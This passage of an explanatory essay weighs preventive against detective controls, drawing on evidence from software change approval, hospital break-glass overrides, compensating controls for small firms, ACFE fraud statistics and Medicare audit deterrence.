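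DORA also analyzed failures separately and found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer of them. (One sentence in the report describes heavy approval as "negatively correlated" with failure rates in earlier research, which would mean fewer failures, but the surrounding text contradicts it.) *Accelerate*, a 2018 book from the same research program, also found no correlation between outside approval and failure rates. The book calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", in a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

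That conclusion is too strong for survey data. As DORA notes, organizations often add approvals because their software keeps failing. A board and a high failure rate may therefore appear together without the board causing the failures. Organizations with over 5,000 employees also performed worse, and DORA suggests both heavy approval processes and tangled software as reasons. A survey taken at one time can't easily separate the effects of the two. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and says they probably came mostly from organizations already familiar with its preferred methods.

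DORA offers a plausible explanation of how approval could increase risk. If a board meets once a month, teams save up their changes and release them together. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault. If a team releases 20 changes one at a time, 2% of its releases fail, and the engineers know immediately which change to undo. If it releases all 20 at once, about 33% of its releases fail, and the engineers have to search through 20 changes to find the fault. The number of faults is the same in both cases, so part of the higher failure rate comes from counting by release. But customers do wait longer for a fix, and changes released together can also interfere with each other. The survey data supported this explanation, since more approvals were associated with slower, larger releases and more failures.

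Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), had better data because it collected firms' records of their technology changes. Its *Implementing technology change*, published in February 2021, covers more than a million changes made in 2019. Firms averaged 35,000 changes each, which implies roughly 30 firms. Overall, 1.6% of changes caused an incident. Among changes that firms classed as major, 3.8% did, although firms scrutinized these more closely, often through a change advisory board.

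Major changes are more complex, and nobody knows how many would have failed without a board, so the higher rate doesn't mean the boards made things worse. The FCA was more troubled that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some boards hadn't rejected a single change all year. It suggested that many boards may mainly coordinate changes rather than check their quality.

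You can't tell how well a board works from its approval rate alone, and the same is true when people approve the actions of AI agents. Suppose a board rejects eight of 100 changes, and 3.8% of the other 92, or between three and four, cause incidents. The board caught about 70% of the bad changes if all eight it rejected were bad, but only about 8% if it picked the eight at random. A board that rejects nothing catches no bad changes, though it may still prevent some if teams prepare more carefully knowing it will review their work.

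Emergency changes offer a rough comparison. Firms shorten some of the usual checks for them because the software is often already broken. The FCA counted over 33,000 emergency changes, and 1.5% of them caused a new incident, slightly less than the overall rate. So less checking didn't obviously lead to more failures. But the FCA warns that firms may not have recorded a new incident when one was already open for the same problem. Engineers may also be more careful in an emergency.

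The FCA found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for over a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones, and it doesn't conclude that firms should control changes less. But like DORA, it found that firms did better with smaller, more frequent releases.

DORA also supports keeping some advance checks. Its current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, recommends that a teammate review each change before release and that software run tests automatically. The teammate's review preserves segregation of duties, since nobody can release a change alone, and it happens while the author still remembers the code. The guidance also recommends monitoring, so that engineers quickly notice bad changes that get through, and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes, much like an approval limit for large invoices.

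Software teams that follow this advice replace a slow preventive control with faster ones and add detective controls to catch the errors those miss. They can let a few more errors through because the errors are quick and easy to correct. The best teams in DORA's survey usually restored service less than an hour after a failure.

### Do preventive controls make employees less motivated?

Someone who has to ask permission for every purchase may stop caring about doing the job well. If so, the harm from advance approval outlasts the delay. This is hard to test because preventive and detective controls differ both in how much freedom they leave workers and in how soon workers learn of their mistakes. A payment program that rejects a wrong invoice takes a choice away from the clerk, but it also tells her about the mistake immediately. If an accountant finds the same mistake at the end of the month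 instead, the clerk was free to act but learns about it weeks later.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Effects of Preventive and Detective Controls on Employee Performance and Motivation*, Christ, Emett and colleagues (2012) studied preventive controls alongside detective controls that gave feedback either promptly or after a delay. The detective control with prompt feedback is the useful comparison because the employee learns about a mistake quickly but isn't stopped from making it. If she performs as well as under a preventive control, a company may be able to get quick correction without making people ask first.

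Allen, Heninger and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Different Types of Internal Controls on Employee Self-Control*, tested whether the same three kinds of control reduce employees' self-control. Some psychologists think self-control tires with use, like a muscle, an idea known as ego depletion. If following controls uses up self-control, employees might behave less ethically afterward, and a control meant to stop fraud could encourage it. In three experiments with 462 participants, the researchers found no significant relation between the type of control and self-control, and no effect on ethical judgments.

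This is reassuring, but only about that one worry. The experiments measured self-control and ethical judgments, so the controls could leave employees as honest as before but still make them bored, resentful or slow. The experiments were also fairly small. If the participants divided evenly, each experiment had about 50 people under each kind of control, enough to detect a big effect but not a small one. And people in a laboratory don't spend years asking the same manager for permission, as employees might.

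The Punjab officers did work under their approvers for years. Officers who could earn a bonus of up to two months' salary spent 14% more time on procurement on average, but the increase came from those with prompt approvers. Those with slow approvers could earn the same bonus but didn't put in the extra time, presumably because they expected the approver to hold up their purchases anyway. The researchers measured the hours officers reported, not how they felt about their jobs. But the pattern suggests that approvals discourage effort when they leave employees little influence over the result. It also suggests that a company that pays its buyers a bonus for low prices while making suppliers wait months for approval may get nothing in return.

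## What do organizations do when a block would stop legitimate work?

Almost every preventive control stops some legitimate work. In the invoice example, a false block cost the company $50, but in a hospital it can leave a patient without medicine. Many hospitals therefore let staff override a block by giving a reason, and check later whether the reason was good. A small firm with too few employees for the usual control may use a substitute instead. Both arrangements depend on someone carefully reviewing the work afterward.

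### Cases nobody thought of

One hospital's software let nurses give a drug only if the scanned barcodes on the package and the patient matched the doctor's order. But it didn't accept two 5 mg tablets as a 10 mg dose, so a nurse with an order for 10 mg and only 5 mg tablets had to withhold the drug or get around the system (Qin, Freebairn and Smith, *Capability Exchange*, 2013).

They also describe a medical organization that moved to stricter software. If a doctor ordered a drug for five hours starting at 5 p.m., but the patient didn't arrive from dialysis until 6, the nurse could give the drug until 11 under the old system. The new one made her stop at 10, so the patient lost the last hour of treatment.

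A programmer could easily add a rule about tablets or late patients, but only after somebody has thought of it. Dekker's 2009 doctoral thesis, *Flexible Access Control for Dynamic Collaborative Environments*, explains why such needs are especially hard to anticipate with health records. Staff pass records between shifts, hospitals and sometimes countries, and use them for billing and research as well as treatment. Nobody can foresee all of these exchanges, and staff have no time for a long procedure each time one comes up. Sampemane, a Google engineer, likewise argues in the 2018 talk *Access management via audit?* that organizations set their access rules at the wrong time and the wrong level of detail.

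Even a precise rule can block legitimate work. In Belgium, family doctors take turns at centers that treat patients at night and on weekends, and each doctor is on duty one day in eight weeks. *Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass* (Preuveneers and Joosen, 2014) presents a software design using the case of a doctor who loses access to the center's records when her shift ends. If a patient's regular doctor calls her the next day to discuss the visit, she can't open the report she wrote.

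Someone has to release each false block, and that person needs both the authority to overrule the system and the knowledge to judge whether the request is reasonable. The nurse knows that two tablets will do but isn't authorized to change the order. A computer help desk may be able to unlock the screen but can't judge the dose. The doctor has both the authority and the knowledge but may be operating on another patient.

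Releasing blocks can take a lot of time. Suppose a hospital's staff open 20,000 records a day and the software wrongly blocks 2% of them, the same rate as the manager in the invoice example. Someone then has to release 400 blocks a day. At five minutes each, that is about 33 hours of work a day, much of it by highly paid staff.

Staff who can't get a release may give the software false information instead. Qin and colleagues mention clinicians who entered a one-liter drip bag as 0.85 liters so that the alarm for a nearly empty bag would ring earlier. This helped the patient by keeping the bag from running dry, but the records could show 15% less medication than the patient had received.

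### How staff pass a block

An override with later review lets someone pass a block by giving a reason, provided the organization logs and examines its use. Hospitals often call this break-glass access, after the glass people break to reach a fire extinguisher.

Suppose a nurse is helping in the emergency room and needs the record of a patient from another ward. The software finds no link between her and the patient, so it denies her request but gives her the option to override the denial. Preuveneers and Joosen show an example screen that warns "You are about to override patient security!" and prompts for a user name, a password and a reason.

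The nurse types that the patient has collapsed and she needs to check for allergies. The record opens for a limited time, and the software logs who she is, what she opens and her reason. Later a reviewer checks the entry, perhaps against the emergency room's list of patients. The hospital can discipline her if she lied. If she told the truth and nurses often help in the emergency room, the hospital should change the rule so that they don't need an override.

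In the Belgian design, patients can opt out of such overrides, but the software warns them that they are also refusing access in an emergency.

An override still has some preventive effect, because an employee who is just curious about a neighbor may stop when she has to type her name and a reason. If she goes ahead, later review can't undo the disclosure, so the recovery share, in the terms of the invoice model, is close to zero. Review is then worthwhile only if it deters people or helps find rules that need changing.

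### Povey and Lampson on letting people through

Dean Povey, a computer scientist in Australia, thought security systems accounted for the risk of letting people in but not the risk of keeping them out. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) describes an employee with a deadline who comes in early and finds that someone has changed the printer settings. She can't print her proposal because she isn't allowed to change the settings herself and the system administrator isn't there. The rule is sensible on a normal day, but in this case it makes her miss the deadline.

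Povey sorts actions into legitimate, dangerous and questionable ones. The rules allow legitimate actions and forbid dangerous ones. Questionable actions, such as changing the printer settings, may be reasonable but need privileges the user doesn't normally have. Ordinary systems block both dangerous and questionable actions. Povey's "optimistic" system blocks only the dangerous ones, and an administrator reviews the questionable ones afterward.

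The administrator could instead set up an exception in advance, such as a small program that lets ordinary users do one privileged task. Povey gives two objections. Many of these programs run with full control of the computer, so attackers look for flaws in them. The administrator also has to anticipate the need, but the printer problem may happen only once.

Optimistic access assumes that users mostly behave well, that they seldom need questionable actions, and that the administrator can repair the damage. Povey made the third assumption a requirement. The system may run a questionable action only if somebody has certified a second action that reverses it, and it must record the details needed for the reversal in a log that nobody can edit. His prototype for the Solaris operating system recorded users' changes to files and could restore the old versions.

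Povey thought this approach suited health care better than accounting, where he judged the risk of fraud too great. The invoice example suggests that he misjudged where it fits. Reviewing a $400 payment afterward can be the cheapest choice if the company usually recovers much of the money, while a hospital can never undo the reading of a record. His reversal rule fits a nurse who changes a record, since the hospital can restore the old entry, but it doesn't fit one who reads it. He built on a theory of commercial security that dealt more with improper changes to data than with secrecy, which may be why he didn't discuss this. His recommendation for hospitals is still reasonable for a different reason: wrongly denying access can kill someone, which is also irreversible.

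Butler Lampson of Microsoft Research goes further in *Retroactive Security* (2013), arguing that computer security should concentrate on dealing with breaches after they happen, because access control has failed. He notes that burglars stay out of his house because they fear jail, and that the financial system is secure mainly because banks can undo almost any transaction. The problem with access control, according to Microsoft's *Retroactive security (slides)*, is that "its job is to say 'No'". Rules written in advance have to cover everything people might do, while a reviewer only has to consider what they did.

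Security researchers at a 2012 conference heard an early version of the talk with "a fair degree of astonishment", according to Bristol Cryptography Blog's *Retroactive Security* (2012).

Lampson would keep access control but make the rules coarser, which he expects would make them more reliable and less of a nuisance. A hospital, for example, might let any doctor on its staff open any patient's record while keeping everyone else out. He considers authentication (establishing who someone is) and auditing the most important features, because a hospital has to identify someone before it can punish them.

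His burglar argument works well for hospital employees, because the hospital knows their names, pays their salaries and can dismiss them. It works badly for a criminal abroad who steals a nurse's password, because the log will show the nurse's name and the criminal has no hospital job to lose. The banking argument also applies only when somebody can still return the money. Neither argument is much help to a patient after an employer has learned their diagnosis.

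Sampemane more modestly suggests that allowing access and auditing it later might work in three situations: emergencies, cases where nobody can write the rule in advance but a reviewer can judge whether the access was reasonable, and cases where the organization has some recourse against the user, for instance as their employer. Hospital overrides seem to fit all three, so they are a fair test of the idea.

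### What happened in Norwegian hospitals

In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on overrides. They found that staff used overrides too often, and too widely across the hospital, for them to count as exceptions. They also concluded that nobody could realistically audit the log for misuse, because it was too large and many of the reasons staff gave were picked from a ready-made list or otherwise uninformative.

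A Norwegian master's thesis by Magnussen and Stavik found a similar pattern. Hospital systems gave employees access according to their role, often to the records of a whole ward. Staff could get past practically every restriction by using the emergency function, and they did so extensively in everyday work. The thesis also simulated the use of such a system in a fictional hospital. At a large hospital, checking every override was infeasible, and even checking a few percent was a very large job.

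The main objection to overrides is that people may need them often, whereas Povey assumed they would need them rarely. Frequent overrides make review superficial and give staff less reason to fear it. A dishonest employee can also hide more easily among hundreds of colleagues who click through the same warning every day for good reasons.

The hospital with 400 false blocks a day shows how quickly this happens. If staff override all of them and a reviewer spends three minutes on each override, she can check 160 in an eight-hour day, or 40%. Suppose staff usually justify an override by picking a menu option such as "treatment", and she recognizes only a tenth of the improper overrides she reviews. An employee who snoops once then has a 4% chance of being caught, and one who snoops ten times has about a 34% chance.

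If the hospital had only 20 overrides a day, the same reviewer, at the same salary, could spend 24 minutes on each, long enough to call the ward. Suppose she then had a 50% chance of recognizing each improper use. She would almost certainly catch someone who snooped ten times. The real workload in Norway was probably heavier than my 400 a day, because in the simulation even a few percent of the entries were a very large job to review.

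The studies don't report how many of the overrides were improper. Most may have been honest, because the normal rules seem to have often denied staff what they needed. But if a hospital can't audit its log, neither the hospital nor its patients know how many were improper.

### Proposed remedies

The most useful remedy is probably to fix the rules that cause the overrides. Rostad and Edsberg found that where staff had given informative reasons, these were a good starting point for working out how to meet the same needs without an override. Suppose half of the 400 daily overrides come from doctors whose access ended with their shift. Extending their access by a week would remove 200 overrides a day, and the reviewer could check 80% of the rest, up from 40% of the total. But those doctors could then look at the records for another week without giving a reason.

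Gunter, Liebovitz and Malin (2011), in *Experience-Based Access Management*, propose doing this continually, using models and tools to reconcile the access people should have with the access the system enforces. This needs care because logs also record things people shouldn't have done. For example, if half of a hospital's staff read a celebrity's record, that doesn't justify opening the record to everyone.

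Hospitals can also base access on the patient's treatment instead of the employee's role. The Norwegian guidance *Fact sheet 14 Access control* describes decision-based access, in which staff can open a patient's record only after a decision to provide care to that patient. The software may record the standard reason, medical care, automatically. A nurse called to the emergency room would then get access because she is treating the patient, whichever ward she belongs to. Magnussen and Stavik expected this to reduce overrides and save staff time unblocking records, but their evidence was a simulation. The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) also recommends fitting access to the process of care. It warns that this process is often unpredictable, so hospitals would still need some overrides.

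Qin and colleagues suggest a way to turn one exception into a rule. The nurse with two 5 mg tablets drafts a replacement order and sends it to the doctor. If the doctor approves, the software cancels the old order and issues the new one. The doctor can also approve all similar exchanges in advance, so the next nurse can make the swap without asking. Only the first case then needs its own approval, when somebody has to think about it, though that nurse still has to reach the doctor. The researchers built a working prototype but did not yet know whether clinicians would find it usable or whether the list of approved exchanges would become unmanageable.

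Other proposals limit what an override can do. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) separates core prohibitions, which prevent disaster, from ancillary ones, which only make a disaster harder to cause. The proposed system always enforces core prohibitions, but it enforces ancillary ones only above a threshold that depends partly on the user's history and how much the organization trusts her. For example, a hospital might let a nurse open an unfamiliar record but never delete one.

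Such limits matter more when software controls equipment. *Controlled BTG*, a paper on connected medical devices, points out that unauthorized access to a device attached to a patient could injure them. Overriding the block on a record exposes private information, but overriding one on a drug pump could lead to a fatal dose. If a hospital sets the same limits on both overrides, it will make records too hard to open or pumps too easy to override.

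In Marinovic's *Rumpole*, users must agree to fulfill duties each time they override a block. The duties can be stricter when the software has missing or conflicting information, and the system can react if the user neglects them. A nurse whose shift the software can't confirm might have to get a colleague to confirm the emergency within an hour. The person who benefits from the override, and who knows most about it, therefore does some of the review. But the duties also add work during an emergency, so a hospital couldn't use this approach hundreds of times a day.

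Dekker would automate more of the review. In his design, a doctor can go ahead even if the patient's consent form is missing or the rules are out of date, but she must later give an auditor a proof that she was entitled to do so. Software checks the proof against the policies and the log. Dekker notes that the Dutch national system for exchanging health records had similarly chosen to check after access. Software can check far more proofs than a person can, but it can't tell whether the facts behind a proof are true. If a doctor enters a false referral to look at her ex-husband's record, her proof may still pass the check.

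Patients can help with this problem. In Norway, people can see who has viewed their shared health data and the reason given, and can report suspected snooping, according to *How health data about you is shared*, a page on Helsenorge, the country's public health website. A patient knows if his ex-wife has no reason to be treating him, which a reviewer might never guess. The number of people who can check also grows with the number of patients, and their help costs the hospital little. But many patients won't look, and those who do may not recognize the name of a laboratory technician who had a legitimate reason to open the record.

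### A substitute for the second person

An override replaces a block with review for a few minutes, but a small firm may replace a block with a compensating control permanently. In the earlier example of a firm with one clerk, the owner checks the bank statement each month so that she doesn't have to hire a second employee at perhaps $45,000 a year.

Smaller companies may have too few accounting staff to divide the work. In that case, under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should evaluate whether the company's alternative controls are effective. To offset a weakness elsewhere, the standard also requires a compensating control to be precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material, meaning large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts. The standard applies to listed companies, but any owner can apply the same test to her own review.

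Suppose the owner gets busy and starts to look only at payments above $1,000, a rule much like the approval limit in the invoice example. The clerk notices, invents a supplier called Allied Office Services and pays it $900 a week. Every payment is below the limit, so the owner never sees one. After a year the clerk has taken $46,800, which is more than the salary the firm saved.

Auditors commonly start from about 5% of pretax profit when they decide what is material. For a firm that earns $400,000 before tax, that is $20,000, and the clerk's total passes that amount with the 23rd payment. The owner's review isn't precise enough, because the owner checks payments one at a time while the loss builds up across many. Lowering the limit to $500 wouldn't help much, since the clerk could switch to payments of $450 twice a week.

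If the firm earned $4 million instead, the same rule of thumb would give $200,000, well above the $46,800 a year. An auditor could then reasonably accept the review, even though the owner would lose just as much money. An owner who cares about theft therefore needs a more precise control than her auditor does.

She could check a random sample of the small payments. Suppose the firm makes 100 a month, four of which go to the clerk, and she examines ten. She has about a 35% chance each month of picking at least one false payment. If she recognizes it whenever she sees it, she will catch the clerk after about three months on average, and he will have taken around $10,000. Checking all 100 would catch him in the first month and take 50 minutes at 30 seconds each, which seems well worth it.

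Adding up payments by supplier is quicker still. A total of $46,800 for a supplier she has never heard of should stand out, though the clerk could split it among several invented suppliers. She should also get the statements directly from the bank so that the clerk can't alter them first.

A different preventive control may be better than any of these. The owner could ask the bank to require her approval before the firm pays a new account or changes the account details of an old supplier. She might get two such requests a month, compared with the clerk's 100 small payments, so approving them would take her a few minutes and delay very little. The clerk could then pay Allied Office Services only after she approved its account. He could still collude with a real supplier who sends inflated invoices, so she would have to keep reading suppliers' invoices.

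### The card industry's stricter test

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets security rules for businesses that handle payment card data. It allows compensating controls, but its conditions are stricter than the PCAOB's. A business can use one only if a legitimate technical or business constraint keeps it from meeting the original requirement. The substitute must meet the intent and rigor of that requirement and give a similar level of defense. It must also go beyond what the standard already requires and be proportionate to the extra risk of not meeting the original requirement. The business must document all of this, and an assessor examines the substitute again at each annual assessment.

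A compensating control must go beyond what the standard already requires, which stops businesses from counting one control twice. The standard's older guidance gives the example of a company that can't encrypt its administrators' passwords as they travel over the network. The company can't compensate with its rules on password length, because the standard already requires those and an eavesdropper can read a long password as easily as a short one.

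PCI DSS's conditions are also useful for a small firm paying for office chairs, though the standard doesn't cover such payments. Having only one clerk is a legitimate constraint. But a review that starts at $1,000 doesn't meet the intent of segregating duties, however large the firm's profit, because the clerk can still make and hide smaller false payments. If the owner would have compared the bank statement with the books every month anyway, that doesn't count as the substitute either, and she needs to add another check, such as approving new payees.

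Under the current version of the standard, a compensating control also can't make up for a requirement the business missed earlier. If the owner starts reading every payment in June, the control covers only payments from June onward. She has to go back through the old statements to find the $900 payments that went out from January to May.

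## How much harm does later detection find and recover?

An owner who reviews her bank statements in June may find every $900 payment her clerk has made to Allied Office Services since January, about $19,500 in all, and still recover none of the money. Saying that detection works may mean that a control finds most bad actions, that it finds them quickly, or that the organization recovers most of what it lost. The invoice model included the catch rate (d) and the recovery share (r) but not time. That was reasonable for a single wrong payment to an honest supplier, which costs about the same whether the accountant notices it after one month or three. But a theft repeated every week costs more the longer it takes to find.

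### What delay costs

The clerk takes about $3,900 a month, so the firm's final loss is

monthly loss × months until discovery × (1 − r).

If the owner finds the theft after one month and recovers nothing, the firm loses $3,900. If she finds it after a year and recovers 60%, the firm loses $18,720. She would have to recover about 92% of the year's losses to bring that down to $3,900.

A catch rate also means little unless it specifies a time period. Suppose the owner only skims the statements and has a 10% chance each month of noticing the false payments. Her review would catch 10% of such clerks within a month, 72% within a year and nearly all within five years. On average, she would take ten months to notice, by which time the clerk would have taken $39,000.

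How often a mistake repeats matters as much as how long it takes to detect. If an AI agent made the same $900 mistake every hour, a one-day delay in detection would allow 24 wrong payments, as many as the clerk makes in five and a half months.

### How long employee fraud lasts

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about people who steal from their employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it and cost $104,000.

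The frauds that lasted longer cost much more. The last column of the table gives a rough loss per month, calculated by dividing each median loss by the midpoint of its time range.

| Time until detection | Share of cases | Median loss | Rough loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 | $11,400 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 | $10,500 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 | $9,700 |
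| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 | $7,800 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 | $8,200 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 | $10,100 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 | $14,700 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 | – |

These figures fit a steady loss of around $10,000 a month fairly well for the first four years. ACFE estimates a loss of $9,400 for every month a fraud continues.

Finding a given fraud a month earlier would not necessarily save $9,400, because the rows describe different frauds, and the long ones tend to involve people in higher positions. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months and cost about $6,300 a month, while those by owners and executives lasted 23 months and cost about $20,700 a month. An executive can take more at a time and is better placed to keep others from looking. Part of the rise in the table therefore comes from differences in who committed the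 fraud.

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds. Internal audit found another 15% and management review 13%, and no other method accounted for more than 5%. More than half of the tips came from employees and about a third from customers and vendors. So later detection often depends on somebody noticing something odd and being willing to report it. That is less likely when nobody witnesses the harm or the victim doesn't know about it.

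Tips were also fairly slow, with a median of 12 months. Account reconciliation, which compares two sets of records such as the ledger and the bank statement, took 8 months, and automated transaction monitoring took 7. Frauds that the organization learned of from the police had typically been going on for two years.

### How much victims get back

ACFE found that 56% of victim organizations recovered nothing, 29% recovered part of their loss and 15% recovered all of it. These are shares of victims, so they don't show what share of the money was recovered. If the partial recoveries averaged half of the loss, victims recovered about 30% of their losses on average. Even if every partial recovery were nearly complete, the average would be below 44%.

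The invoice example assumed 60%. With half that share, detection alone was the cheapest choice over a much narrower range of losses. But most wrong invoices aren't thefts, and it is much easier to recover money from a supplier who wants more orders than from a clerk who has stolen and spent it.

Some victims may not have tried very hard to recover their losses. Organizations referred only 54% of the cases to law enforcement. Among those that didn't, 51% said that internal discipline was enough and 35% feared bad publicity. An owner who only fires her clerk stops the theft but doesn't get the money back.

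### The frauds missing from the sample

ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who committed the fraud. These conditions suit a study of how fraud happens, but they make the figures a poor guide to how well detection works.

Surveys of detected fraud leave out the frauds that nobody has found. Suppose 100 employees start stealing, and their employers eventually catch 60 of them, half of those within a year. A survey of the 60 cases would correctly report a median of 12 months to detection, even though the employers caught only 30 of the 100 thieves within a year.

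Asking examiners for their largest case makes the losses look too big and probably the durations too long, since large frauds tend to last longer. About 29% of the examiners had investigated more than 20 frauds in the past two years, and the largest of that many is not typical. The missing frauds probably have the opposite effect on durations, so the true median could be above or below 12 months.

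Most victims in the survey recovered nothing, even though they knew who had taken the money. The overall recovery rate is probably even lower, because the survey excludes cases in which nobody identified the culprit.

The same problem affects ACFE's comparisons of controls. Organizations that carried out surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000, compared with $149,000 for those that didn't, and found frauds in 8 months instead of 16. Surprise audits may well have limited some losses, but finding more small thefts would also lower the median. Suppose five companies with surprise audits each suffer one theft, of $5,000, $20,000, $80,000, $150,000 and $400,000, and find all five. Five companies without surprise audits suffer identical thefts but find only the three largest. The median detected loss is $80,000 in the first group and $150,000 in the second.

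ACFE acknowledges that nobody may ever be able to measure the full extent of fraud. Its widely quoted figure that organizations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud is an estimate by the examiners. ACFE gets its global total of more than $5.5 trillion by applying that 5% to the output of the world economy.

### Errors in US government payments

An organization can learn how many bad actions it misses only by examining a random sample of everything it does, including actions nobody suspects. Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for elderly and disabled people, reviews a random sample of the bills it receives to estimate its total errors.

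GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) adds up estimates from 15 federal agencies for 64 programs. The agencies estimated that they made about $186 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2025, meaning payments they shouldn't have made or made in the wrong amount. About $153 billion of this was overpayments. The total leaves out some programs at high risk of error, such as Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which gives cash to poor families and has no estimate.

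The total was $24 billion higher than the year before, largely because some programs reported estimates after not doing so in 2024, according to Fox Business' *Federal government made $186B in improper payments last fiscal year*. So the increase is weak evidence that agencies became more careless.

The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, warns in *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025* against treating the total as money the government could save. It notes that the total includes payments agencies couldn't confirm as proper or improper because documents were missing. Some of those payments were probably correct.

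Medicare may estimate from a random sample that it overpaid by billions, but it knows which bills were wrong only within that sample. Somebody has to find the others one at a time before Medicare can ask for the money back. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, cites estimates that more than half of wasteful federal spending goes undetected.

Recoveries can be small compared with the errors. In 2012, near the peak of Medicare's largest audit program, private auditors reclaimed $3.15 billion from hospitals. The same amount would be less than 6% of the $57 billion in improper payments that Fox Business reports for Medicare in 2025, though the comparison is rough because the $57 billion covers more than hospital stays. Judged only by the money they recover, the audits would seem to do little about improper payments.

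### The Medicare audits

In a 2024 article in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Shi, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied what hospitals did once they expected these audits.

Medicare pays a hospital a fixed amount for each patient it admits, based mainly on the diagnosis and usually not on how long the patient stays, so short stays are very profitable. The hospital could also keep the patient under observation without admitting them. This often looks the same to the patient and probably costs the hospital about the same, but Medicare pays only a third to a half as much. Officials suspected that hospitals were admitting many patients who didn't need to be admitted.

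In 2011, Medicare began letting private firms audit past admissions and reclaim the payments for unnecessary ones. A firm's software flagged a suspicious bill, and a nurse or other medical professional read the patient's records and decided whether the admission had been necessary. The firm kept 9–12.5% of the money it reclaimed. The hospital paid no fine, but it lost the income from treatment it had already paid for.

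In 2011, 57% of these manual reviews found nothing wrong, 37% found that Medicare had paid too much and 6% that it had paid too little. A false alarm meant some paperwork for the hospital, but the patient had already received treatment. If Medicare had required approval before each admission, a mistaken refusal could have kept a sick person out of the hospital.

The auditors chose the hospitals and bills that looked worst, so comparing audited hospitals with others would be misleading. Medicare had divided the country into four regions, each with its own audit firm, and some firms audited far more than others. Shi therefore compared hospitals within 100 miles of a regional border with their neighbors on the other side. One hospital in Oklahoma had 1.44% of its admissions audited, while its neighbors in Kansas averaged 5.42%. Because a hospital's own behavior might attract audits, she predicted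 its audit rate from that of other hospitals in the same state.

Before 2011, admissions on the two sides of the borders followed similar trends. Afterward, hospitals with more audits admitted fewer patients. When auditors examined an extra percentage point of a hospital's admissions in 2011, its admissions were 1.9% lower by 2012. Stays of two days or less, which officials worried about most, fell by 4.6%, while longer stays barely changed.

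Shi estimated what that extra percentage point was worth per hospital by 2015. She calculated this in two ways because Medicare later gave back much of the reclaimed money.

| Per hospital, by 2015 | Medicare gives back 68% | Medicare keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Fees paid to auditors | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Payments reclaimed | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Savings from fewer admissions | $1.85 million | $1.85 million |
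| Total savings | $2.08 million | $2.57 million |
| Savings per dollar of fees | $24 | $29 |

In reclaimed money alone, the program returned about $2.60 per dollar of fees, and would have returned $8.20 if Medicare had kept everything it reclaimed. Most of the savings (89% in the first version and 72% in the second) came from hospitals deciding against admissions because they expected an audit. Officials counted only the recoveries when they assessed whether the program was worth its cost, and the invoice model also left out this deterrent effect.

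The precise return is uncertain. Averaged over all five years, total admissions fell 1.5%, which could be due to chance, although the fall over time and its concentration in short stays make that less likely. The $24 figure also counts only the auditors' fees as a cost. Hospitals spent five times that amount on complying, about $455,000 each, or $178–218 for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. With that spending included, the return drops to between $3.80 and $4.70 per dollar, which is still good.

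The hospitals' administrative costs rose in 2011 and returned to normal after about a year, although the audits continued. Hospitals spent some of the money on software that compares a patient's record with Medicare's rules while the doctor is still deciding whether to admit the patient. Medicare's detective control therefore led to a preventive one run by the hospitals, which know the patients.

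### Did patients pay for the savings?

Fewer admissions would be a bad result if hospitals had turned away people who needed treatment. Shi tested whether this had happened by using a rule that Medicare introduced in 2013. Under the rule, auditors could no longer question whether a stay had been necessary if the patient's time in the hospital included two midnights. Someone who reached the emergency room at 11:30 p.m. needed to stay only a little over 24 hours to pass the second midnight, while someone who arrived at 12:30 a.m. needed nearly 48. The stays of patients who arrived after midnight were therefore more likely to be audited, for a reason unrelated to their health.

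In Florida, where the public data include arrival times, hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit patients who came after midnight. For moderately severe cases, the chance of admission fell by up to a quarter. Yet these patients' chance of returning to a hospital within 30 days didn't rise relative to that of patients who arrived earlier in the night. This suggests that most of the avoided admissions weren't needed, though return visits are an imperfect measure of health and the data don't record deaths after patients leave.

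The hospitals put these patients under observation instead of sending them home, so the share under observation rose by the same 0.7 points. At least in this group, much of the saving probably came from Medicare paying less for fairly similar care. Medicare had been overpaying, so this is a real gain for it, but it frees fewer beds and nurses than "savings" might suggest.

### When later detection is worth most

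The Medicare auditors had an advantage over most fraud examiners, because hospitals have known addresses, money in the bank and a continuing need to bill Medicare. Hospitals still fought the demands, and Shi reports a backlog of 800,000 appeals before administrative judges by mid-2014. Medicare paused almost all of the audits and offered to pay hospitals 68% of each disputed claim if they dropped their appeals. Hospitals dropped nearly 350,000 appeals and received $1.5 billion. An organization needs to budget for disputes as well as audits, even when the other party can repay.

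The effect on behavior was harder to undo. Admissions stayed low in 2014 and 2015, when there were few audits. Hospitals had already installed the software, and they knew that auditors could later look back three years.

Other kinds of audit change behavior less. One study of tax audits that Shi cites found only 42 cents of deterrence for each dollar that auditors corrected on a tax bill. Medicare's audits deterred about $8 for each reclaimed dollar it kept, or $2.60 if it had kept them all. A company shouldn't assume that its own reviews will deter as much as Medicare's.

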